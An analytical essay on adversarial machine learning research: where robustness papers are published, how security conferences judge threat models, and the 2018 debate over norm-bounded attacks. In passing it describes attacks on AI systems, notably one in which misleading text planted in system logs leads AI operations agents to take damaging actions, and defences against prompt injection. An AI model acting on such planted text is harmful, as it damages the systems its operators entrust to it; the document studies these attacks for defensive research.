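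The policy probably spread through people who work on both conferences. Papernot, a member of SaTML's steering committee, is a program chair of IEEE S&P for 2026 and 2027. Carmela Troncoso, who chaired SaTML's program with Papernot in 2024, sits on the steering committees of both conferences. Alina Oprea, the general chair of IEEE S&P 2026, reviewed for SaTML that year, as did at least three of the associate chairs of IEEE S&P 2027. SaTML's steering committee also has members from outside security, including Zico Kolter (machine learning), Been Kim (interpretability) and Timnit Gebru (AI ethics).

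### Does a separate conference isolate the subject?

A specialist conference could cut the subject off from the people who most need to hear about it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner presented their criticism of gradient-hiding defences at ICML, to the community that had designed and reviewed them. The same paper might have changed fewer minds at a meeting of 163 people, most of them already worried about attacks. Prestige is also a concern, because a young researcher with a strong result has good reason to try IEEE S&P or NeurIPS first. If a specialist conference received mainly what those venues rejected, eventually few people outside the specialty would read its papers.

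SaTML is too small to have done much of this so far. Even if all 34 of its 2024 papers would otherwise have gone to IEEE S&P, their absence would hardly have been noticeable among the 261 published there. Its authors still publish at the other conferences, and anyone can read their preprints. SaTML also has a committee suited to judging position papers and interdisciplinary work, which is a benefit even if the most celebrated attacks continue to appear elsewhere.

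The risk of isolation would grow if reviewers at the larger conferences began to reject robustness papers because they thought the work belonged at SaTML. That is less likely at IEEE S&P, which shares personnel with SaTML, than at the general machine learning conferences, where SaTML's organizers and reviewers have no comparable presence on the program committees. Established researchers still publish at SaTML. David Wagner, who helped break defensive distillation in a 2017 IEEE S&P paper, co-authored two papers on the first day in Munich. One trains a filter to remove injected instructions from data before a language model reads it. The other protects a model that answers questions from retrieved documents. It has the model answer from separate groups of passages and then combines the answers, so that a few malicious passages cannot control the result.

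## How much of the research has moved?

In 2025, "ML/AI/LLM Security" was the largest topic at NDSS. Robustness researchers may have stopped sending their papers to machine learning conferences, but the topic could also have become the largest without any author changing venue, because both kinds of conference were growing quickly and language models had given security researchers something new to attack.

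### A measure of movement

Let S be the number of robustness papers that the four main security conferences publish in a year, and M the number that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR publish. The security share is then:

**security share = S / (S + M)**

SaTML draws on both communities and has so far been small, so this measure leaves it out.

The share matters more than S alone, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose S is 20 and M is 80 in one year, which gives a share of 20%. Five years later, S is 60 and M is 340. Security conferences now publish three times as many robustness papers, but M has more than quadrupled, so the share has fallen to 15%. Anyone who attends only security conferences will still think the field has moved there. The share rises only when S grows by a larger factor than M.

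A rising share doesn't prove that anyone moved, either. If S goes from 20 to 60 while M drops from 80 to 40, the share reaches 60% and the total stays at 100, which suggests that 40 papers' worth of research moved. If S instead goes from 20 to 120 and M stays at 80, the share is also 60%, but newcomers who never considered NeurIPS could have written all the extra papers. Alternatively, existing authors could have moved while newcomers replaced them at the machine learning conferences. Distinguishing these cases requires tracking where individual authors publish over time.

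S and M also depend on what counts as a robustness paper. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do something its developers trained it to refuse. If papers on jailbreaks count, S can rise because security researchers have switched to that topic, even if the older work on image classifiers is still published at the same venues.

### Submissions to NDSS

*NDSS'25 Statistics* (Okhravi and Pöpper, 2025) reported 1,311 valid submissions, up 89% from 694 the year before. NDSS accepted 211 of them, or 16.1%. "ML/AI/LLM Security" ranked first among both accepted and rejected papers, ahead of the analysis of software, firmware and hardware.

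In the NDSS Symposium's *NDSS’25 Insights*, program co-chair Christina Pöpper wrote that the organisers could "only speculate" about the causes of the increase in submissions. But she noted that Chinese conference rankings had just promoted NDSS to their top tier, which seemed to have brought in many more submissions from Chinese authors. The United States and China had the most accepted papers, with 97 and 96 respectively.

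A better ranking could affect the security share differently depending on where authors would otherwise have submitted. A paper that would have gone to USENIX Security leaves S unchanged, because it only moves between security conferences. A paper that would have gone to NeurIPS adds to S and subtracts from M, which is relocation. A paper that would have gone to a minor journal adds to S without changing M. The submission totals cover every topic in security, so they can't show how common each case was.

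Pöpper instead attributed the prominence of AI to the security community's "rapid and necessary pivot" to the problems that generative AI raises, which would mean that existing security researchers changed subject. She also noted that AI papers did not have the highest acceptance rate, and suggested that the area might be noisy and of mixed quality. According to Okhravi and Pöpper, papers on large-scale critical infrastructure had the highest rate. AI therefore had the most accepted papers because so many were submitted, and there is no sign that reviewers favoured it.

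The published statistics rank the topics but do not include the number of papers in each, so S is unknown even for this one conference and year.

### Growth of the older conferences

The four security conferences were expanding well before ChatGPT. *Unveiling the Sentinels* (2023), a study of how well AI performs at peer review in cybersecurity, lists the number of papers in their proceedings:

| Year | ACM CCS | NDSS | IEEE S&P | USENIX Security | Total |
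|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 151 | 68 | 60 | 85 | 364 |
| 2020 | 121 | 88 | 104 | 156 | 469 |
| 2021 | 196 | 90 | 115 | 246 | 647 |

The total number of papers rose by 78% in four years. If the share about attacks on machine learning had stayed the same, the number of those papers would also have risen by 78%.

The expansion has continued. IEEE S&P published more than twice as many papers in 2024 as in 2021, and its organisers wrote in *IEEE Security and Privacy Symposium 2026* that the number "continues to grow substantially each year". NDSS accepted 265 papers for 2026, nearly three times as many as in 2021.

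Research on adversarial machine learning was also growing in some countries. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) counts English-language articles on the subject by the country of their authors. Researchers in China contributed to 8,984 articles from 2019 to 2024, about 27% of the world's total. Over that period, output grew by 105% in China and 395% in India, but fell by 9% in the United States, which contributed to 6,064 articles. ETO doesn't divide its figures by venue, but they fit Pöpper's explanation fairly well, since Chinese researchers were writing more papers and Chinese rankings had just promoted a conference where they could submit them. That would raise S without taking papers from NeurIPS, which presumably also received more papers from China.

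### Counting robustness papers at security conferences

Finding S properly would require sorting every paper in the four conferences' proceedings. The closest substitute is *Awesome-ML-Security-and-Privacy-Papers*, a volunteer list of machine learning papers from those conferences. The next table counts its entries on evasion by year and by the kind of input the attacker alters. In the table, "software" mostly means malware.

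| Year | Images | Audio | Software | Text, video and graphs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 9 |
| 2021 | 4 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| 2022 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 11 |
| 2023 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 11 |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 15 |

These are minimum figures. Volunteers miss papers, one title for 2024 appears twice by mistake, and the table omits some smaller sections of the list, such as attacks on physical objects. The yearly changes within a column are too small to mean much.

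Evasion research at security conferences grew, but it probably did not take up a larger share of their programs. The listed papers made up about 2% of everything the four conferences published in 2020 and in 2021. By 2024 the number of listed papers had risen by two-thirds, while IEEE S&P alone had grown to two and a half times its 2020 size.

Counting by session title gives a much higher share. In dblp's *34th USENIX Security Symposium 2025* (2025), the first 15 sessions contain nine papers each. Four of these sessions are about AI: two on the security of language models, one on their privacy and one on images. They contain 36 of the 135 papers, or 27%. This is far above 2% mostly because the two counts cover different kinds of research. The AI sessions include papers on extracting personal information, watermarking generated text and identifying which language model an application uses,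 and few of these would have counted as robustness research in 2020.

Session titles can also mix unrelated subjects. ACM CCS's *Program Schedule Overview* for 2025 has categories called "LLMs and Web Security" and "Usability, Blockchain and Machine Learning". The first two papers under "LLMs and Web Security" in dblp's *32nd CCS 2025* (2025) don't concern the robustness of a model. The first uses a language model to solve CAPTCHAs, and the second measures how websites use robots.txt, a file listing the pages that automated crawlers should avoid.

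Searching paper titles is not much more reliable. Of the 43 papers accepted for NDSS 2026 whose titles begin with A or B, seven mention LLMs or language models in the title. Three of the seven use the model as a tool, for example to find bugs in industrial controllers. A search for "adversarial" would return a paper on detecting residential proxies, which disguise where internet traffic comes from, but miss *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems*, even though it is about evasion.

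Automatic classifiers can process far more papers, but they have the same difficulty with boundaries. Carlini used to keep a list of preprints on adversarial examples, which reached 13,697 entries by September 2025. Waseda University (2026) has continued it with a classifier trained on the words in those entries. The classifier found 2,806 more preprints by 1 September 2026, or roughly 240 a month. In tests on entries held back from training, it separated relevant papers from irrelevant ones almost perfectly. Yet its selection for August 2026 includes a paper, scored at 73%, on using machine learning to detect SQL injection, a conventional attack on the databases behind websites. It also includes dozens of papers on jailbreaks, prompt injection and poisoned document collections. Most of these probably belong to adversarial machine learning in the broad sense, but the monthly totals would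 be badly misleading as a count of work on altered images. Because preprints often appear before a conference has accepted them, the list measures the size of the field and not where its papers are published.

### The machine learning side

Nobody appears to have published yearly counts of robustness papers at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. Without those counts, the share of research published at security conferences cannot be calculated for any year, so there is no trend to report.

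If 2% of the 5,290 papers in the main track of NeurIPS 2025 had concerned robustness, that would be about 106 papers, seven times the number of evasion papers on the volunteer list for all four security conferences in 2024. The 2% is an assumption borrowed from the security conferences, but even at 0.5%, NeurIPS alone would still have published more.

Literature reviews that record where the papers they cover appeared offer another way to estimate the share. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) collected the attack and defence papers cited in 16 SoK papers on AI security and privacy. *Landseer* (2026) reviewed defences for machine learning models. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues, 2025) reviewed attacks on models for tabular data, such as loan applications or records of network traffic.

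| Review | Papers covered | Security venues | Machine learning or AI venues | Security share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang | Attacks and defences, including privacy | 279 | 629 | 31% |
| *Landseer* | Defences | 7 | 28 | 20% |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Attacks on tabular models | 14 | 14 | 50% |

Only the row for *Landseer* uses exactly the seven conferences in the definition of S and M. Zhang's AI category includes computer vision conferences, and Dyrmishi and colleagues also counted journals and workshops.

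Zhang's 31% is the best available estimate because it is based on 908 papers, but it may be too high. All 16 SoK papers came from security conferences or SaTML, and their authors probably know the security literature best. The 31% also includes privacy research, which security conferences have long published. For defences alone, Zhang's figures give 23%, close to the 20% in *Landseer*.

The even split for tabular models probably reflects what those models are used for. Of the 53 papers that Dyrmishi and colleagues reviewed, 19 dealt with cybersecurity applications such as phishing, spam and network intrusion. An attack on an intrusion detector clearly suits a security conference, so the security share varies with the subject. The overall figure could therefore rise simply because researchers wrote more about intrusion detectors and less about photographs.

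These estimates pool many years, so they show how the research is divided but not whether the division has changed. Zhang plotted the cited papers by year and found that the numbers of attack and defence papers both fell after 2022. Zhang attributes this to the time it takes to write and publish an SoK paper, which always leaves recent work underrepresented. The same delay would distort a yearly security share calculated from the citations.

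### Following one author

The most direct test of migration is to see where people who published robustness research at machine learning conferences published it later. Nicholas Carlini, who helped to break both defensive distillation and the gradient-hiding defences, is a natural first case because he has worked in both fields throughout. The table counts all his papers at the seven conferences, including a few on subjects other than attacks and defences. The counts come from dblp's *Nicholas Carlini*, with additional entries for 2025 from ML Anthology's *Carlini, Nicholas*.

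| Year | NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR | Four main security conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 1 | 4 |
| 2022 | 8 | 2 |
| 2023 | 9 | 2 |
| 2024 | 4 | 2 |
| 2025 (minimum) | 8 | 1 |

If anything, Carlini's papers have shifted away from security conferences, from appearing mainly there in 2021 to appearing mainly at machine learning conferences in every year since. But the numbers are small, and one unusual year accounts for most of the change.

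Of his 11 papers at security conferences, seven are mainly about privacy, three are about poisoning and one is an SoK on watermarks for AI-generated content. None is mainly about evasion, though he published at least six papers on evasion at the three machine learning conferences in 2022 and 2023 alone. One of them, *Preprocessors Matter!*, examined the software that prepares an image before it reaches the model, and it appeared at ICML even though its subject seems suited to security reviewers. He also published two papers at SaTML, one of them on evading classifiers while making as few suspicious queries as possible.

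Carlini and his co-authors seem to have chosen venues by subject. They sent the most visible privacy attacks, such as extracting training data from language and image models, to security conferences, and kept most work on adversarial examples at machine learning conferences, where its main audience was. His other attacks on language models do not show a move to security conferences either. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* appeared at NeurIPS in 2023, and *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* appeared at ICML in 2024.

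Carlini is a very prolific author with many collaborators, and his choices may not be typical. Two papers by his collaborators Chawin Sitawarin and David Wagner point the other way, but they are weak evidence of migration. Sitawarin and Wagner worked with him on a 2023 ICLR paper about image classifiers that first recognise the parts of an object, a design meant to make them more robust. Two years later, Sitawarin and Wagner, with others, published StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, at USENIX Security. They had changed subject as well as venue, and Wagner had already been publishing at security conferences for years.

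### Language models and the change of subject

Recent security conference programs show the change of subject. In the session on images at USENIX Security 2025, seven of the nine titles name a diffusion model, a text-to-image system or a vision-language model. The papers cover ways to bypass the safety filters of image generators, hide backdoors in them, or stop people from using them to imitate someone's pictures. Ordinary image classifiers, which dominated robustness research for a decade, were almost absent, even though the session was about images.

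Some of this work continues older research under a new name. An attacker who searches for a string of characters that makes a language model ignore its training is solving much the same problem as Szegedy and colleagues did with images. If a group that once sent image attacks to ICLR now sent jailbreaks to NDSS, it would make sense to say that its research had moved.

Other papers have no such predecessor. For its 2026 symposium, USENIX accepted an attack by Pasquini and colleagues on AI agents that companies use to run their computer systems. These agents use logs and other records of a system's behaviour to diagnose faults and try to fix them. Pasquini and colleagues sent the system requests designed to cause errors, which put misleading text in the records. The agents then misdiagnosed the fault and took actions that damaged the system. Like an adversarial example, this is a malicious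 input to a trained model, but it involves no image or norm bound, and it exploits a kind of product that did not exist when ICLR was publishing defences for CIFAR-10. Counting it as robustness research raises S, even though no research has moved from a machine learning conference.

Researchers can also change topics without changing venues. Dyrmishi and colleagues found that the number of papers on attacking tabular models rose from 2018 to a peak in 2021, then levelled off. They suggest that interest in generative AI may have drawn researchers away. Security and machine learning venues published equal numbers of these papers, so the loss of interest did not necessarily change the balance between them.

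The available numbers establish two of the three explanations for the growth of AI at security conferences. The conferences and the field both grew, which the totals show without any need to classify papers. The subject also changed, as the session titles show, although nobody has measured how much of the work on language models continues earlier robustness research. The third explanation, relocation, remains untested, and the evidence above is consistent with research having moved or not.

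Anyone with a few weeks and access to the public proceedings could test whether researchers have migrated to security conferences or followed a new subject there. They would take everyone who published on evasion at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR between 2018 and 2020, trace where those people published from 2023 to 2026, and label each later paper by the system it attacks or defends. Some people cross in each direction every year, so they would also need to run the same check on authors who began at security conferences. If the first group had moved toward security conferences even in its papers on image classifiers, that would be migration. If it had moved only in its papers on language models, the new subject would be the more likely cause.

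## What do security conferences require of a machine learning paper?

For 2026, two of the four main security conferences, USENIX Security and ACM CCS, introduced rules on what a paper about attacking or defending a machine learning model must contain. All four may also reject a paper without full review if its connection to security seems too weak.

### The threat model at USENIX Security

For its 2027 symposium, USENIX has a separate page for authors of machine learning papers. Each paper should include a threat model that sets out:

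- the attacker the authors have in mind
- the threat surfaces, which are the parts of the system an attacker could target, including parts other than the learning algorithm
- how general the attack is
- how practical the attack is

USENIX does not define generality or practicality, so authors have to guess how much evidence reviewers will expect.

Robustness papers must also involve an adversary who deliberately tries to disrupt the system, whether by causing any error or a particular one. USENIX excludes work that mainly makes a model function better, and gives robustness to noise and to "spurious artifacts" as examples. A spurious artifact is an accidental pattern that a model has learned to rely on, such as a ruler that appears in many photographs of cancerous moles. A study of how fog affects a car's camera would therefore be out of scope, but a study of someone projecting false lane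 markings onto the road would not.

Security conferences still allow work on norm-bounded perturbations. USENIX lists adversarial examples among the relevant attacks, alongside poisoning, prompt injection, jailbreaks and model theft. It also welcomes research on how a defence affects the performance of a model or the system around it. Authors could use the formula from Mądry and colleagues, provided they explain who would make such a perturbation and why.

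USENIX warns that it will desk-reject papers it considers out of scope. It says only that papers "should" provide a threat model, but leaving one out would be risky because, in USENIX's general call for 2027, the chairs reserve the right to desk-reject a paper for any reason they think necessary, including failure to follow the call.

Authors also have to choose the right field for their paper. USENIX asks them to file an attack on a security product's model under that product's field, so a new attack on a phishing detector goes under web security. Of the four published papers that USENIX gives as examples, only one belongs under the security of machine learning, and it benchmarks prompt injection attacks and defences. Counting only the papers under that heading therefore misses attacks on phishing and malware detectors, the kind of work that adversarial machine learning began with.

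### The other three conferences

The 2026 call for ACM CCS lists the same four items in almost the same words, but says that papers "must" provide them. As an example of generality, it suggests showing that an attack works across different model architectures or families. Attacks and defences have to assume "plausible threat models that could occur in practice", and papers have to link their evaluation to the threat model. This last condition is meant to prevent a paper from describing a spammer in its introduction and then running the usual image experiments on CIFAR-10.

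ACM CCS excludes more kinds of work than USENIX does. It rules out collections of examples and "trial-and-error probes", which probably means papers that list prompts that got past a chatbot without explaining why they worked. It also excludes pure theory that offers no "actionable security insights" and work on general properties of models, such as robustness to natural noise, that has no clear implications for security.

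CCS lets authors argue that their machine learning paper needs no threat model. They can do so in the statement of about 200 words that they submit to explain their choice of track, the division of the conference that will review the paper. The statement is due by the registration deadline, a week before the paper, and authors cannot change it afterwards. The chairs desk-reject papers whose statement is empty or "dubious".

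At NDSS, a sub-committee on "Topic Concerns" screens papers that may not fit the 2027 symposium. It looks for a clear relation to real systems and networks. Its examples of poor fit include papers that contribute mainly to AI or machine learning, and papers that focus on a mathematical proof without implementing or evaluating anything. A theorem about how much change to its input a classifier can withstand would fall into the second group without experiments. If the paper added experiments on standard image datasets, it would still need a connection to a real system.

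The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P) has the most general requirement. Papers for 2027 need a "clear application to security or privacy", and theoretical papers must make a convincing case that their results matter in practice. Its 2026 call listed four machine learning topics, including new attacks on machine learning systems and the verification of security properties of learning algorithms. A paper on verified robustness would fit the verification topic, but NDSS might question its fit.

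### When the rules appeared

The specific rules are recent, but the general test of relevance is older. USENIX's *CfP* for the 2024 symposium simply listed "Adversarial machine learning" as a topic. Papers on it, like those on every other topic, needed a clear application to the security or privacy of computing systems. For 2025, USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2024) replaced this topic with "Security of AI" and kept the general test.

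The four-part threat model appears in the 28 July 2025 version of the call for the 2026 symposium (USENIX, 2025). The first papers were due on 26 August, so unless USENIX had announced the rule elsewhere, authors had about four weeks to adapt work they had probably begun much earlier. The text for 2027 is almost identical.

ACM CCS had a track called "Machine Learning and Security" in 2024 and 2025, with no special conditions. For 2026 the organisers renamed it "Security and Privacy of Machine Learning" and added the new rules. First-round papers were due in January 2026, about five months after the first USENIX deadline under the new rule. CCS probably took the four items from USENIX, since the wording is very close and CCS openly follows USENIX's 2026 ethics policy.

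The CCS organisers say they set the rules because machine learning has spread throughout security research and they want papers to reach the right track. Submissions were also growing fast, and the pressure on reviewers may have contributed. Researchers had also criticised the field's assumptions. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, which USENIX published in 2024, compared the threat models in research with answers from 271 people who use AI in industry. All the threat models applied to some real systems, but researchers often assumed the attacker had information that is seldom available in practice.

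### A defence for a moderation filter

An invented example shows what the four statements require. Suppose a social network uses an image classifier to block pornographic uploads. A research group improves the classifier with adversarial training, using the ℓ∞ limit from Mądry and colleagues, and measures its robust accuracy against an attacker with full knowledge of the model. To submit this work to USENIX Security, the group has to describe the attack that its defence is meant to stop, because the last two statements concern attacks.

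| Statement | What the group could write | What reviewers might object to |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A spammer who advertises a pornographic site and wants pictures to stay up long enough to attract visitors. The spammer can open new accounts and see which posts survive, but cannot see the model's parameters. | The attacker in the experiments knows the parameters and keeps every pixel within ε of its original value. The spammer does neither. |
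| Threat surfaces | The upload form, the software that resizes and compresses pictures, the classifier, and the reports and human moderators that catch what the classifier misses. | The experiments feed altered images straight into the classifier. |
| Generality | Adversarial changes often transfer between models, and the defence works for three network designs. | Every attack in the tests stays within the same limit. A spammer could crop a picture, add a border or put text over it. |
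| Practicality | Accounts are cheap, and software can upload pictures automatically. | The paper does not report how many uploads an attack needs, or whether the network would ban the account first. |

The group would probably have the most trouble justifying the limit ε, because the spammer can make obvious changes as long as customers still recognise the picture. It has a better answer to the complaint about access, since a defence that withstands an attacker who knows everything about the model should also withstand one who knows less and keeps to the same limit. But this argument doesn't cover a spammer who ignores the limit.

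Robust accuracy is also a poor measure of the spammer's chances. Suppose the improved filter still blocks 60% of prohibited pictures under the strongest permitted attack. A spammer with five interchangeable pictures needs only one to get through. If each has an independent 40% chance, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. A spammer without access to the model might do worse, but the group would have to run that experiment to know by how much.

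Reviewers may also ask how the defence performs on unaltered images, because adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on them. If the filter wrongly blocked 3% of lawful pictures instead of 1%, a network that receives a million lawful pictures a day would block 20,000 more each day, even when nobody was attacking it.

A test on a real network would be the most convincing evidence that the attack is practical, but it would require uploading pornography to a service that other people use. In its 2026 ethics guidelines, USENIX tells researchers who experiment on live services to weigh the burden on the provider and the harm to users, look for other methods, and keep the experiment as small as they can. It also expects them to consider team members who may have to look at disturbing material. The group would probably build a copy of the upload system and use harmless pictures in place of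 the prohibited ones. This test would be safer but would provide weaker evidence that the attack works in practice.

Despite these problems, the paper has a good chance of avoiding desk rejection, because the spammer is a deliberate adversary. If the group had reported the same training method on CIFAR-10 and named no attacker, the paper would not have met the robustness condition. A version that helps the filter handle blurry phone photographs would be out of scope.

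The group could answer most of the objections with different experiments. It could let the attacker crop and cover pictures as long as people still recognise them, send every picture through resizing and compression, and count how many uploads it takes to get one past the filter. This would take months, and the group might find that adversarial training hardly helps. For ICML, it could leave out the spammer and present the original results as a better way to train classifiers.

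### Procedure

Authors used to machine learning conferences also have to learn different procedures. The table compares the current rules at the four security conferences. Each reviews papers in two rounds, or cycles, per edition.

| Rule | USENIX Security 2027 | ACM CCS 2026 | IEEE S&P 2027 | NDSS 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and models | Due three days after the paper, or authors explain why not | Due with the paper (three days later in the second cycle), or authors explain why not | Strongly encouraged with the paper | Strongly encouraged after acceptance |
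| Ethics | Appendix recommended | Appendix required if the work raises concerns | Field on the submission form, then a section in the final paper | Optional section |
| Disclosing vulnerabilities | Authors encouraged to consult the 2026 guidelines, which expect disclosure on discovery | Part of the ethics appendix | By the rebuttal deadline, with rare exceptions | Authors report or discuss a plan if the flaw is serious |
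| Papers per author in each cycle | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| After a rejection | No resubmission in the same edition | No resubmission in the same edition | No resubmission for one year | No resubmission in the same edition |
| Major revisions | No | No | No | Yes, once |

The rules on artifacts could matter a good deal for defences, since many have failed when other people tested them. USENIX wanted code and data only after acceptance for 2025, but for 2026 it required them at submission so that reviewers could use them. It accepts some reasons for withholding material, such as preventing the use of an attack before defences are in place. In 2024, ACM CCS already expected authors to share artifacts with reviewers. Reviewers at both conferences can now run a defence and try to break it, but neither conference requires them to.

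At IEEE S&P, reviewers may count a failure to disclose a vulnerability as a reason for rejection. The duty to disclose comes from research on ordinary software, where a vendor can usually fix the flaw. It applies easily to a jailbreak of a commercial chatbot, because the authors can tell the company. It is less clear whom they should tell about an adversarial example for a standard image classifier that anyone can download, or what that person could do about it.

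Limits on the number of papers an author can submit have spread quickly. CCS had none in 2024, applied one to its second cycle in 2025 and extended it to both cycles in 2026, when USENIX also introduced one. USENIX keeps an author's first seven papers and drops the rest, while IEEE S&P rejects all the papers of anyone who registers more than six in a cycle.

The lack of major revisions is a particular problem for robustness papers, because reviewers often want a defence tested against a stronger attack. USENIX stopped offering major revisions for 2026 and now allows only changes that take about two weeks. NDSS reviewers can set specific tasks, such as new experiments, and authors in the summer cycle had three weeks to complete them. IEEE S&P has no such revisions, though reviewers may request new material during the rebuttal.

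Some rules on reporting ethics have loosened. In 2026, USENIX could desk-reject a paper if its ethics appendix was missing or had the wrong title. USENIX's *Announcement and Preliminary Call for Papers* (2026), revised on 7 July, only recommends the appendix and notes that established research methods should need little ethical analysis. Reviewers still assess the ethics of every paper and can reject it on those grounds. IEEE S&P also stopped requiring an ethics section in the submitted paper and now collects the information in a form. USENIX still asks for a threat model.

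USENIX also stopped inviting replication papers, which test whether earlier results hold up, after encouraging them for 2025 and 2026. Researchers who break a published defence with a new attack can still submit an ordinary research paper, but a group that carefully repeated ten evaluations and found most of them sound would now find it harder to publish there.

### Compared with NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR

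Security conferences differ most from general machine learning conferences in scope. NeurIPS's *Call For Papers 2026* invites interdisciplinary work on subjects from computer vision to neuroscience. A paper on robustness to fog or a theorem about which perturbations a network can tolerate would fit that scope, even with no attacker involved.

Resubmission also works differently. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR each have one main deadline a year, so authors whose paper is rejected from one usually submit it to another within months. The one-year resubmission ban at IEEE S&P has much the same effect as an annual deadline. It restricts authors mainly because the symposium has two cycles, and they could otherwise resubmit in the next one.

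NeurIPS has its own Code of Ethics and protects submitted code. Reviewers may use submitted code only for the review, and may not share it with other people or with language models that the conference has not approved. The security conferences protect artifacts in similar ways. For example, ACM CCS may remove reviewers from its committee and ban them from future service if they use the material for anything other than the review.

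ICLR is the most open about its decisions. It posts reviews and authors' replies on a public website, even for papers it rejects. IEEE S&P publishes a meta-review of up to 500 words with each accepted paper, listing the committee's reasons for accepting it and any remaining concerns. Authors can publish a reply of the same length. If they address a concern in the final version, a committee member removes it from the meta-review. The symposium does not publish its reasons for rejecting papers, including those it turns away as out of scope.

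### How reviewers apply the rules

The written rules leave a lot to judgment. Two reviewers could easily disagree about whether the spammer's attack is practical or a threat model is plausible. At NDSS a small sub-committee decides whether a paper fits, while at USENIX the chairs decide. Under the same rules, a strict chair could reject many robustness papers and a lenient one almost none.

There is very little evidence about what the conferences do in practice. None of the four appears to publish how many machine learning papers it desk-rejects as out of scope, or how many its reviewers reject for a weak threat model. The topic rankings from NDSS do not help, because they do not include the reasons for rejections.

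With the new rule, the USENIX chairs may have written down what reviewers already expected, partly to warn newcomers from machine learning. All four papers that USENIX recommends as examples come from its 2024 symposium, before the rule existed. The attack on AI agents by Pasquini and colleagues, which USENIX accepted for 2026, easily meets the rule because it has an outside attacker, a threat surface in the system's own records, and a plausible way to reach it. But reviewers might well have accepted it a year earlier.

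The meta-reviews at IEEE S&P are probably the best source for further research. A researcher could collect those for robustness papers and count how often the committee objected to an unrealistic attacker. The count would understate the problem, because papers with the worst threat models would have been rejected and authors can have a concern removed by fixing it. It would also cover only IEEE S&P, the one conference of the four with no special rule on machine learning or on papers from another field.

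## Should a robustness paper have to name an attacker?

The demand for a named attacker is much older than the rules at USENIX Security and ACM CCS. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams et al., 2018) argued that papers on defending classifiers mostly studied "abstract, toy games" unrelated to any specific security concern. Goodfellow, one of its five authors, dissented in the paper itself from parts of the argument.

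They criticised only papers that claimed a security benefit. They did not object to older work on spam, malware and network intrusion, or to researchers who studied small perturbations for other reasons.

### The argument of 2018

Their case has three steps:

1. A defence improves security only relative to an attacker with particular goals, knowledge and options.
2. Real attackers seldom have to limit themselves to tiny changes.
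3. A defence against tiny changes may therefore protect nobody.

Spammers once got past filters by misspelling suspicious words, and Sculley, Wachman and Brodley designed a filter that withstood this trick. The filter still made mistakes in the worst case, but it was useful because spammers really were misspelling words.

For the second step, Gilmer and colleagues sorted attackers by what they can submit to the model:

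| Type of input | What the attacker can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | Alter a given input, but only so that nobody can see the difference | None found |
| Content-preserving | Alter a given input visibly, as long as its content survives | A pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the picture to avoid detection. The viewers don't mind. |
| Non-suspicious | Create any input that seems genuine to a person | People banned from a building disguise their faces without alarming the guards. |
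| Content-constrained | Create any input that carries the necessary content | Spam has to advertise something, and malware has to run. |
| Unconstrained | Create any input at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face. |

The norm-bounded setting is closest to the first row, the only one for which Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing example. The match is still poor, because moving a whole photograph sideways by one pixel is hard to notice but, for most photographs, is a large change in every common norm.

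They also examined the examples that other papers had used to justify studying tiny changes. The most common was a stop sign altered to fool a self-driving car. A vandal could more easily knock the sign over or put a bag over it, and that would work on every car. Cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind blows some down. Similarly, a driver who wants to avoid camera fines doesn't need an adversarial number plate. A clear spray that overexposes photographs of the plate makes it unreadable to both the software and the people who review the photographs.

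Four months later, *AdVersarial* (2018) gave an example for the empty row. Some ad-blockers analyze how a web page looks to a person and hide whatever resembles an advertisement. A publisher wants readers to see a normal page while the blocker misses the advertisement, so it has a reason to make nearly invisible changes. This counterexample is good but narrow, because it has two conditions that the usual CIFAR-10 experiments leave out: the publisher can alter only some elements of the page, and the changes have to keep working when other parties' content changes.

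Gilmer and colleagues also tested what happens when an attacker ignores the limit. They attacked the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which was then the best defence on MNIST and which nobody had broken within its ℓ∞ limit. When they changed the background pixels freely but left the digit legible, the network's robust accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled it, after a median of six tries, and required no knowledge of the network.

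### Counting an attacker's tries

An attacker who can choose any input may not need to alter one. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary inputs until the model gets one wrong. If the model errs on a fraction r of ordinary inputs and the tries are independent, this takes 1/r tries on average.

An example with invented numbers shows how a defence can help this attacker. An undefended classifier misclassifies 5% of ordinary inputs, so the attacker finds an error after 20 tries on average. Adversarial training raises the classifier's robust accuracy from zero to 50%, but it raises the error rate on ordinary inputs to 13%. The attacker now needs about 8 tries on average (1/0.13). If the service blocks an account after three tries, the attacker's chance of success rises from 14% (1 − 0.95³) to 34% (1 − 0.87³).

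The defence looks much better if the attacker has to use one particular picture and can change it only slightly. This attacker always beats the undefended classifier but beats the defended one only half the time. Nobody can say which classifier is more secure without knowing which attacker they will face.

Gilmer and colleagues concluded that a defence that increases ordinary error should count as making a system less secure. Goodfellow disagreed. *A Research Agenda* (Goodfellow, 2019) points out that lowering ordinary error is not a defence either, because an attacker who finds one mistake can submit it repeatedly. An attacker with 10,000 submissions needs about 50 to find a mistake in a classifier with 2% error, and can repeat that mistake with the other 9,950. Limiting the attacker's success rate to 5% would require the classifier to err on only about one ordinary input in 10,000, which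 is probably impossible for many tasks. In the invented example, the attacker needs either 20 tries or 8 to find a mistake and then succeeds every time.

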